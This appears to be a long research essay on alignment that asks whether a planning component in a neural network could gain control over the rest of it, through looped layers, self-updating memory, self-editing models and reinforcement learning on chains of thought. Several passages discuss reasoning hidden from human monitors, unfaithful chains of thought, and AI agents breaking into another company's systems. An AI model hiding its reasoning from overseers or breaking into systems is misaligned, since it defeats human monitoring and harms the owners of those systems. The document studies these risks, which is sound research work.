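### Three readings of the claim

A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* considered three interpretations of its claim that a general component could gain control of the network. Training might directly give the component more computation or write access. The component might become able to break into the computer that stores the network's weights and edit them. Or training might produce a network that treats its input text as a programming language. The component could then choose tokens that keep the loss low and also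 control the network's instincts on the next forward pass.

The commenter could not see how a direct grant would work in the architectures of 2023. In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same layers, and nothing turns the network's output into a change to its weights. Training can enlarge a planner by reusing neurons and attention heads that did something else, but this only redistributes a fixed amount of arithmetic. But if the designers add a weight that affects, say, how many times a layer runs, gradient descent can raise that weight whenever more runs would lower the loss.

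A break-in would give the component real write access, but the access would come from a flaw in the machine and from actions the network took with whatever tools it had, not directly from gradient descent. Training might still teach the network a lot about computer security, because the knowledge helps with its tasks. If gradient descent gave the component write access directly, that access would probably develop in small steps, each of which lowered the loss. A break-in doesn't require such steps, and better security can prevent it whatever the network's architecture.

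AI agents can now break into computer systems. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) mentions an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents broke into another company's systems, which is different from editing their own weights.

A component could steer a language model through the text the model writes, without any new architecture. Each token becomes an input to later forward passes, so a component that affects the choice of a token can also affect the computations that use it. The token might set a goal or settle a conflict for as long as it remains in the context. But it doesn't change the weights, and other components also influence which token the model writes. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning trains models to use their own text, so this possibility is less far-fetched now than it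 seemed in 2023.

Ruthenis expected general AI to need some ability to reprogram itself while in use, and he doubted that ordinary transformers would be enough. His prediction is therefore mainly about networks that can compute for longer, keep more of their results, or change their own weights.

### How much one pass can compute

A 32-layer transformer applies all 32 layers to every token, whether the next word is easy to predict or is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. Expert routing changes which blocks of weights a token passes through, but usually not the number of layers.

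In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can do in a single pass by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for at most three 1s outputs 0 when four of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output.

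Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem assumes that the precision of a transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce such a transformer's whole calculation. Longer inputs may require more gates, but not a longer chain of them. If some widely believed conjectures about computation hold, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. They also list the general form of AI planning among the problems that such transformers can't solve perfectly.

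This limit does not rule out a planner in a transformer. It applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve small cases or find good approximate plans. It also does not apply to a model that reads back its own output.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how large a problem a network can solve with a given number of layers. One problem they studied was telling whether any route connects two points on a map of links, which is equivalent to telling whether any sequence of moves leads from a starting situation to a goal. They showed that 32 layers are enough for maps of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for maps of up to about 2.1 billion. Every two extra layers therefore double the size of map the network can handle.

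Depth is valuable here because a network can join routes end to end, doubling their length each round, so seven rounds can turn routes of one link into routes of 128. However, this works only if the whole map is in the input. A problem described by 31 yes-or-no facts has about 2.1 billion possible situations, far more than any model could take as input. A planner for such problems has to explore selectively, which may take many sequential steps.

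The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does for another problem, recognising strings that follow simple grammatical rules. The depth their trained networks needed closely matched the theory.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gains depth by passing its activations through the same layers several times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the prediction. Each run of the block computes

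new state = block(input, old state).

With 32 runs, the network has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though it stores the weights of only eight. During training, the researchers varied the number of runs at random around an average of about 32. Whoever operates the finished model can choose the number of runs.

When the model ran the block 32 times, it solved about 42 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems under the more lenient of two marking rules. It solved none when it ran the block once. The researchers also trained a version that always ran the block once. After 180 billion tokens of training, this version solved about 2 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for the looped model. Their scores were much closer on a test that mainly requires recalling scientific facts. However, the looped model also used far more computation, which gave it an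 advantage in the comparison.

Between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, the looped model's mathematics score roughly quadrupled when its shared block of layers ran 32 times. Its scores with a single run of the block hardly changed on most tests. Geiping and colleagues concluded that training had encoded the later improvements entirely in the repeated runs of the block. The comparison is crude because training seldom used a single run, but it suggests that the block accounted for a growing share of the model's ability. However, the block may hold many heuristics as well as any planning the model does.

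Gradient descent can fail to make use of extra computation that a design offers. In an earlier training run, the network quickly learned to ignore the state left by the previous run of the block, and its predictions were equally good whether the block ran once or 32 times. The network learned to use the loop only after the researchers changed how it scales its activations and reduced the step size.

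Later models suggest that the approach is useful beyond one experiment. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, two looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their looped layers, they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, the advantage came from better use of knowledge, with no increase in the capacity to store it.

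The benefit of each extra run shrinks, however. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), which looped a four-layer model up to 12 times, accuracy followed

accuracy = *α* × log(effective depth) + *β*,

where *α* and *β* are constants for a given kind of task. Going from 24 to 48 effective layers therefore adds only as much accuracy as going from 4 to 8.

Looping also weakens Vendrov's objection that a transformer's later layers can't reuse a search procedure learned in an earlier one. A looped block can apply the same weights to a goal on one run and to a subgoal on the next. Geiping and colleagues hoped that a network with much computation and few parameters would learn general strategies, since it would have less room to memorise. No one has yet tested whether looped models learn general-purpose search.

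### Who decides how long to compute

If an operator fixes the number of runs, no component can get more of them. Geiping and colleagues also tried a rule that ends the runs once two in a row give almost the same next-token predictions. Under this rule, the model needed 3.5 more runs on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, and its scores on a conversation test showed little loss. A component that kept changing the predictions would receive more runs. But the researchers added the rule after training, so gradient descent had never favoured any part of the network for taking longer.

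A network can also learn when to stop. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes how this works in the Universal Transformer, a looped design from 2019. The network learns from an average of its outputs on all runs, weighted according to when it tends to stop, plus a penalty for time. Suppose three successive runs would lower the loss by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.03, and each adds a penalty of 0.05. Training then favours stopping after two. If a better planner made the third run lower the loss by 0.08, training would favour three.

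The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German research team's 12-layer model, with about 200 million parameters, in which each layer could run repeatedly and learned when to stop. When each layer could run up to three times, the model scored 22 per cent higher on mathematics than the same model without loops, but hardly any better on everyday knowledge. It also scored 6.4 per cent higher on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation.

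Early layers learned to repeat very little and late layers much more, although the loss did not explicitly penalise repetition. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the direct grant of computation that the commenter could not picture, because training gave some layers more computation than others. But the extra computation goes to a whole layer, so any heuristics in a late layer also run more often. To favour a planner in particular, the stopping rule would have to detect when the planner was doing useful work.

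#### From research models to products

In September 2026, several reports linked looping to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Infobae wrote that the news site The Information had described a technique that made Astra more capable but hid part of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that report confused but did not deny that the model had greater depth. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes Astra to be a looped transformer. It quotes Pachocki saying that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, referred more cautiously to "architecture rumors".

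If the factor of two is right, the extra depth is modest. A 120-layer model that runs all its layers twice can do as much sequential processing as a transformer with 240 separate layers, but it has less room for knowledge because it has half as many weights. A loop that ran thousands of times before each token would be a much larger change, and nothing in Pachocki's remark suggests one.

Training large looped models also poses an engineering problem. Developers often spread a model's layers over many processors, which pass activations from one to the next. In a looped model, activations also have to return from the last processor to the first, which standard schedules don't allow for. In *A Pipeline-Parallel System for Depth-Recurrent Models*, Xi, Qin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent described this problem as underexplored and presented what they believed to be the first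 such training system for looped transformers. They tested it on models with 8 billion to 60 billion parameters. Its peak memory use was up to 32.8 per cent lower than when training an ordinary model of the same effective depth.

Adding loops to a finished model seems to achieve much less, because extra runs help a component only if training has prepared it to use them. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, from the small company Digisensus, reports running some middle layers of two Qwen models two or three times without retraining them. None of the many settings tested raised the score on a broad knowledge test beyond noise, and some lowered it. An earlier paper had found a gain of 2.6 percentage points for a much smaller model.

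### Memory that outlasts a pass

A standard transformer stores some of the activations from each token for later passes to use. Later passes add to this record but don't revise it, and a new conversation normally starts without it. If a planner computes something useful that never reaches the text, other components can read it only from those stored activations.

A recurrent network instead has a state that it rewrites at every step, and this state can carry a learning process as well as facts. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind described recurrent networks that had learned to learn in this way. They trained a network by reinforcement learning on many related tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines whose chances of paying out differed from one episode to the next. The network received its last choice and reward as inputs. After the researchers froze its weights, it still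 got better at each new task as it played, because its activations kept track of what had happened.

A simple rule shows how activations can do this. A network could store an estimate of how often a machine pays out and revise it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (reward − old estimate).

Suppose a network's internal state holds an estimate of a machine's average payout, and the network moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards each new payout. If the estimate is 0.5 and the machine pays out 1, the estimate rises to 0.6. If the machine then pays nothing, it falls to 0.48. Gradient descent built this rule during training, but the rule changes the network's behaviour without any further gradient step. A planner that wrote its current goal into such a state could direct any component that read it. This would be control in the sense of setting goals, and it would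 last until the state was cleared.

Rewritable states are also spreading in large language models. Digisensus found that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B keep a running memory that they update in place. The company counted this model among the most popular open-source models in October 2026.

Looped models can also keep a state from one token to the next. Geiping and colleagues' model normally starts each token from a random state. When they started it from the previous token's final state instead, it needed one or two fewer runs on average to settle. The model hadn't been trained to do this, yet its earlier processing evidently remained useful to later passes without being written out as text.

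### Weights that change in use

Some designs add to the frozen weights a second set that the network changes as it reads. Let *M* be one of these temporary weights, *k* a signal that the network uses to look something up, and *v* the value it should find there. A common rule is

new *M* = old *M* − rate × (old *M* × *k* − *v*) × *k*.

If *M* and *k* are both 1, *v* is 3 and the rate is 0.5, *M* rises to 2. Applying the same update again raises it to 2.5. Apart from a constant factor, the update is the same gradient step used in training to reduce squared error, but the network performs it while running. Its frozen weights determine *k*, *v* and, in many designs, the rate. The running memory in the Qwen layers uses a rule of this kind, adjusted so that old contents fade.

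So limited write access was already in wide use by late 2026, and gradient descent can increase how much of it a component has. Suppose a planner writes its conclusions into *M* and several heuristics read them. With *k* equal to 1, one update moves the memory a tenth of the way to the planner's conclusion at a rate of 0.1, and nine-tenths of the way at a rate of 0.9. If the heuristics make fewer errors with the planner's conclusions, training can raise the rate by changing the frozen weights that set it. The planner's power over the heuristics would then grow in small steps, much as Ruthenis predicted.

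The planner can change what the heuristics read from memory, but not the frozen weights that determine how they respond to it. Training can also make the heuristics ignore the memory in situations where the planner tends to be wrong. The memory normally resets with each new text, which erases anything the planner wrote there.

Researchers have proposed designs that loosen some of these limits. In test-time training, the memory is itself a small model, sometimes a neural network, that keeps learning from the text as it arrives. Titans, a design from Google researchers, changes such a memory more when the incoming text is surprising, as measured by the gradient of the memory's error, and lets older contents fade. In a self-modifying design, the changing weights also help determine their own next update, so the network can change how it learns.

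Nested Learning, from some of the researchers behind Titans, treats a whole model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts change with nearly every token and others only after many. Information from one text could then change the slower parts and so affect how the model handles later texts. A planner that could influence what reached the slower parts would gain more from this than from a memory that doesn't last.

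SEAL, a method for self-editing language models, gives a model indirect access to its ordinary weights. Given new information, the model writes its own training examples and can choose some of the training settings. A separate program fine-tunes the model on them and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of examples that led to better results. A component good at writing such examples would gain influence through this process, and the changes it caused would last.

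A model that chooses its own training material still has limited control over what it learns. Gradient descent determines which weights change, and the effect may differ from the intended one. The developers' program also decides whether to apply an edit at all. But a planner in such a system could choose which of its conclusions became habits, which AlphaZero's search and the distilled language models could not do.

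Titans, Nested Learning, SEAL and test-time training with larger memories are known mainly from research papers, not widely used products. Networks with simple running memories were in large-scale use by late 2026, but those memories are much further than these methods from what Ruthenis had in mind, which was the ability to rewrite instincts.

### Two levels of learning

The human brain is the usual example of an inner learner that learns faster than the process that made it. Evolution shaped the brain slowly, by changing genes, and the brain then learned things that no gene contained. Some alignment researchers expect gradient descent to produce a similar inner learner, which would soon gain abilities much faster than training could add them.

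Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the comparison fails because ordinary AI training lacks evolution's two levels of learning. A brain that updates twice per second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, the time evolution takes for one generation. Before culture, almost everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. In his view, the human leap came from passing on this learning and did not require a sudden improvement in how the brain learns.

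To repeat that history, developers would have to create an inner learner whose aims did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope considered this a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about capability. Developers spend most of their computation on training one large model directly. He also pointed to a well-known method that had an explicit inner learner and used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers removed nearly all of that loop and got about the same performance.

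Networks with changing memories have two levels, but the proportions are very different from those in Pope's account. A layer that updates its memory once per token makes 4,096 updates while reading a text of 4,096 tokens. Pope's figure for a human generation is about 300,000 times that number, and still 1,200 times the number for a text of a million tokens. At the end of each text, the system also loses what the inner learner found unless it saves the memory, as animals without culture lose what they learned.

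Pope's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden leap from ordinary training. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a planner could gain control, because a planner could come to prevail over heuristics without learning faster than gradient descent. It is also less reassuring about systems that save what they learn between runs, since those would have a counterpart to culture. Pope himself thought rapid progress could come from AI systems that deliberately sought out useful training data, which is close to the aim of SEAL. He expected such progress to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thought researchers could study it in existing systems.

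### Planners that have authority by design

Gradient descent doesn't need to put a planner in charge if the designers have already done so, as AlphaZero's designers did with its search. Many agents built on language models also have a planner that is in charge by design. An outer program asks the model for a plan, then gives each part of the plan to a separate run of the model as instructions, so the planning run sets the other runs' goals. All of the runs may use the same weights, so the planner is a role in the system and need not correspond to any particular part of the network.

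The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious version in 2022. His design for an autonomous agent has separate parts for perception, modelling the world, evaluating outcomes and choosing actions. Another part, the configurator, adjusts these for the task at hand, so it would have control in the strict sense from the beginning. By 2026 the design was still a research programme, whereas AlphaZero's type of search had long worked in games and agents that separate planning from execution were in wide use.

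A component's control over the rest of a system is easier to inspect when developers design it than when it develops in training. Developers who build in a planner know where it is, can record the goals it receives, and can replace it. AlphaZero's developers also fixed its goal, which is to win the game. A language-model planner's goal is harder to fix because the model works from a written instruction, which it may misinterpret.

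Training can still shift influence away from a planner that formally makes the final choice. If the planner is a search that chooses only among moves a network proposes, a heuristic in the network can in effect decide the move by giving one candidate nearly all the probability. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.99 and ten others 0.001 each. A search with little time may hardly examine the other ten, so it will nearly always choose the high-probability move.

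## Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

In the 2023 comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the idea of a network picking tokens to steer its own heuristics on the next forward pass seemed "super exotic". Next-token training does little to produce such a network. The model predicts each token of an existing text, and its next input is the real next token, whatever it predicted. Its predictions therefore have no effect on its later passes, so gradient descent cannot reinforce them for steering those passes.

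Reinforcement learning on chains of thought removes that obstacle. The model writes out its reasoning, with each token becoming input to later passes, until it gives an answer, which a program scores. A token that helps later passes reach a better answer raises the reward, even if a person would have been unlikely to write it next.

### One update, step by step

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and used reinforcement learning alone to train it into R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right layout, but nothing assessed the reasoning itself.

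The training program then compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right layout, so only correctness matters, and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. A gradient step makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

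Now suppose that all 16 attempts reach the same mistaken intermediate result. In five of them, the model writes "wait" and checks its working, and three of the five end correctly. In the other 11 it carries on without checking, and one ends correctly because a second mistake cancels the first. The advantages for writing "wait" add up to about 4.0, and those for carrying on add up to about −4.0. Averaged over the 16 attempts, the gradient on the score for "wait" relative to carrying on is about 0.25. If a step of size 1 acts directly on that score, the probability of "wait" rises from 31 to about 37 per cent.

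The word "wait" helps only because later passes respond to it by checking. When a check succeeds, both "wait" and the tokens of the check have positive advantages, so the same update makes the network more likely to write the word and makes later passes more likely to respond to it with a check. Over many questions, these updates can give an ordinary word a function much like that of a command in a programming language.

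The method assigns credit crudely, giving a pointless digression in a correct answer the same advantage as the check that made the answer correct. These errors in credit should tend to cancel out over many questions, and R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could eventually change.

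If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the training signal. This resembles gradient starvation, because once heuristics reliably solve a kind of problem, that kind of problem stops strengthening deliberation. The signal also disappears if all 16 answers are wrong. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a line of reasoning only after the model has written it, and a model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16.

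### What written steps make possible

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long a calculation it can do in one pass. Each token it writes adds another pass through all the layers, so a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can send a result through up to 32,000 layers in sequence. To follow a ball under shuffled cups, for example, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each pass then has to work out only one swap, however long the shuffle is.

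Text also lets later layers influence earlier ones. In a standard transformer, a result from layer 20 stays in the stored activations, but only layers above 20 can use it on later tokens. It can reach the early layers only if the network outputs it as text, because each new token enters at the first layer. A planner in layer 20 could therefore direct a heuristic in layer 3 only through text. This channel is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

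Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that how much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's abilities depends on how many tokens it may write. If that number can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing out steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve some problems whose steps must follow one another. Without the written steps, these problems would require more layers as they got longer.

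*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on how much text it can write. The proofs typically use the written tokens to store the machine's current state and the contents of its tape, and the network carries out the machine's steps one by one as it writes.

Looping the layers can also provide the extra steps, though it leaves no text for people to read. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

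These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Ruthenis made the same distinction in 2023, in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He considered it practically certain that some transformer with a chain of thought would be generally intelligent, but was only about 70 per cent confident that existing training schemes, or obvious tweaks to them, would fail to find it. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning changes what gradient descent rewards but leaves the architecture alone, so it bears on his forecast about training.

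### Longer answers

Later models have far surpassed R1-Zero, but its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped. The old limit had presumably been cutting off some answers that would have earned a reward.

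The box-pushing network also learned to take more time, but each extra step lowered its score. R1-Zero had no penalty for extra tokens, so even a tiny benefit could lengthen its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished R1 model, which went through several further stages of training, generally writes less for simple questions than for hard ones but still sometimes reasons at excessive length about simple ones. The lack of a penalty in R1-Zero's training may help explain the excessive length.

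At one point in R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without explicit teaching. But the base model's training text already contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge.

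Each token runs the whole network, so longer answers give more computation to every heuristic as well as to a planner, if the network has one. The growth in length therefore shows that training came to favour more deliberation, but not that one component gained at the expense of the others.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of this training by making small additions to the base model. They used a trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a pattern that made the base model perform that kind of step when added to the base model's activations.

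They then let the base model write answers while the trained model ran alongside it. When the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers read a category from the trained model's activations and added the matching pattern to the base model. They measured how much of the benefit of training this recovered:

recovery = (combined score − base score) ÷ (trained score − base score).

On a set of school mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 69.5 per cent, the trained model 97.2 and the combined system 95.5, so the combined system recovered about 94 per cent of the gap between the other two. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three mathematics tests, recovery averaged about 76 per cent, although the researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. In two of these models, choosing the category at random cut recovery to between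 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the patterns with random ones made the base model score lower than it did alone.

Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the base models could already perform the steps and that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use each one. Recovery averaged only 11 per cent for four other models, which had learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Imitation therefore seems to have taught them methods their base models lacked, though the researchers acknowledge that their patterns may just have captured those changes poorly.

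Recovery averaged 76 per cent, but in the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning it was about 90 per cent on the easiest test and only 49 to 60 per cent on the other two. Much of what these models gained on harder mathematics is therefore still unexplained. A planner that works through subproblems also spends much of its effort on "when", that is, on deciding what to do next, and in this experiment the trained model made all of those decisions. Venhoff and colleagues call the timing rules heuristics, but their method can't distinguish a large set of such rules from a single procedure.

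Mathematically, the update can strengthen only what the model already writes occasionally, which suggests a limit on new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) looked for that limit partly by measuring coverage, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in many attempts. It found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used, and that the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed during training. It also found, as Venhoff and colleagues did, that imitating another model could add new patterns of reasoning.

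Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of questions it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two questions on any attempt. With 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its chance on the first question to 90 per cent and lowers its chance on the second to zero, its average score on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but it can no longer solve the second question, however many attempts it gets.

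Coverage can overstate ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. High coverage is therefore evidence of ability only if sound reasoning led to the correct answers.

New abilities are also harder to distinguish from old ones when a solution requires many steps. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step solution about six times in a million attempts. If training raises that rate to 90 per cent, the model will complete the solution 35 per cent of the time. It could already take each step before training, but it almost never completed all ten.

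*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base with a curriculum, which controls the order of the questions. This is plausible because training needs successful attempts to strengthen, and starting with easier questions could make success on hard ones more likely. If practice on easier questions raises the chance of solving a hard one from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the chance that 16 attempts include a success rises from 1.6 to 56 per cent.

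*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only a small part of the network, even though developers usually allow it to change all the weights. This fits the view that such training mostly redirects existing abilities. It is weak evidence on its own, though, because changing a few weights can greatly alter behaviour if they determine which of the network's computations run, as a router's weights do.

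### When reasoning and action disagree

A model can identify the right action in its reasoning and still take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this "knowing-doing gap" in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. It resembles the test of precedence described earlier, in which a planner and a heuristic favour different outputs.

The experiments used noughts and crosses and two kinds of gambling task, in which the model repeatedly chooses among options and learns how well each one pays. Besides the gap, the models had two unhelpful habits: greediness, or settling on whichever option has paid best so far and leaving others untried, and frequency bias, a tendency to repeat actions that appear often in the context. After reinforcement learning on reasoning the models had written themselves, they explored more and the gap narrowed.

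One can measure the gap between a model's reasoning and its actions by counting how often it follows habit instead after its written reasoning has identified the best action. In an invented example, this happens in 60 of 100 decisions before training and 25 of 100 after. The drop could mean that reasoning now overrides habit more often, or that training has changed the habits themselves. If the model has acquired a habit of trying neglected options, its habits will agree with its reasoning more often, and the gap will narrow even if the model is no more likely to follow its reasoning when the two conflict.

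Researchers could separate these explanations by editing the reasoning to recommend an option that neither habit nor the evidence favours. If the model follows the edited recommendation more often after training, written reasoning now overrides habit more often; otherwise, the improvement probably came from better habits. Schmied and colleagues' result is consistent with either explanation, but it shows that rewarding outcomes can bring a model's actions closer to its existing knowledge.

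### Whether the text causes the answer

A reward for the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to describe how the network reached it, or to be easy to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

In 2023, Ruthenis doubted that even people do much of their reasoning in words. He thought a person's inner monologue was a translation of more abstract thinking, useful mainly for communication, and that whatever process chose the next word did most of the thinking. He was more than 98 per cent confident that using natural language for the thinking itself would take a prohibitive amount of computation. R1-Zero's results are evidence against that estimate, at least for competition mathematics. They are consistent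 with his view of where the thinking happens, since all of the model's computation takes place in its forward passes. The important question for this report is whether later passes depend on what the text contains.

If a model reliably solves a serial problem that is too long for a single pass, its intermediate results must return to the early layers, and they can only do so through the text. On an easier problem, the network may have computed the answer before it writes any reasoning. Differences in difficulty might therefore explain the conflicting evidence, mentioned earlier, on whether models plan longer answers in advance.

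Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that writing out the reasoning often does matter. In one, the J-space experiment described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space entries, and Claude's performance on school mathematics fell less when it wrote out its working than when it did not.

The other is the steering experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. In the best case, steering the base model on about 12 per cent of tokens raised its score from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent. This could not have happened if the model had fixed its answers before it started writing. However, the steering may also have affected later passes through the stored activations, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the process of writing affects the answer than that the words themselves do.

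Further training can also change how much the chain of thought affects the answer. If a model distilled to answer directly, like Yu and colleagues' model, still wrote out its reasoning, that reasoning might have little effect on its answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's final answer depends on a particular line of its chain of thought by editing that line. Suppose the model has written 21 as an intermediate result, and researchers change it to 22 before letting the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, it depended on that line. If the model corrects the 22 back to 21, the edited text was still an input to the later computation, but other parts of the network overrode it.

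### Which kinds of control this affects

Token steering as the commenter imagined it requires text that directs later passes and a general component that chooses the text. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning clearly produces such text, but no experiment has identified the component. Every layer contributes to the choice of each token, and a heuristic that reacts to unusual-looking results could produce "wait" as readily as a planner could. The categories that Venhoff and colleagues read from the trained models show that their activations contain information about the next step, but do not show that any one part of the network decides it.

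The evidence is strongest for the broadest of the four senses of control, a growing share of behaviour, but that evidence concerns written reasoning as a whole. Schmied and colleagues' results are relevant to precedence, but they don't yet show whether the model's reasoning became stronger or its habits improved. The steering experiment is relevant to goal-setting because changing the kind of step the model takes next redirects the work that follows. That influence lasts only as long as the text and the stored activations do.

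None of this evidence shows a component making lasting changes to other components. The text a model writes does not alter its weights while the model is running, but it can lead to such changes later. In training R1, DeepSeek collected correct answers from an intermediate version of the model, including about 600,000 examples of reasoning, and used them to train a later version. DeepSeek's staff and programs decided which examples to keep and carried out the training.
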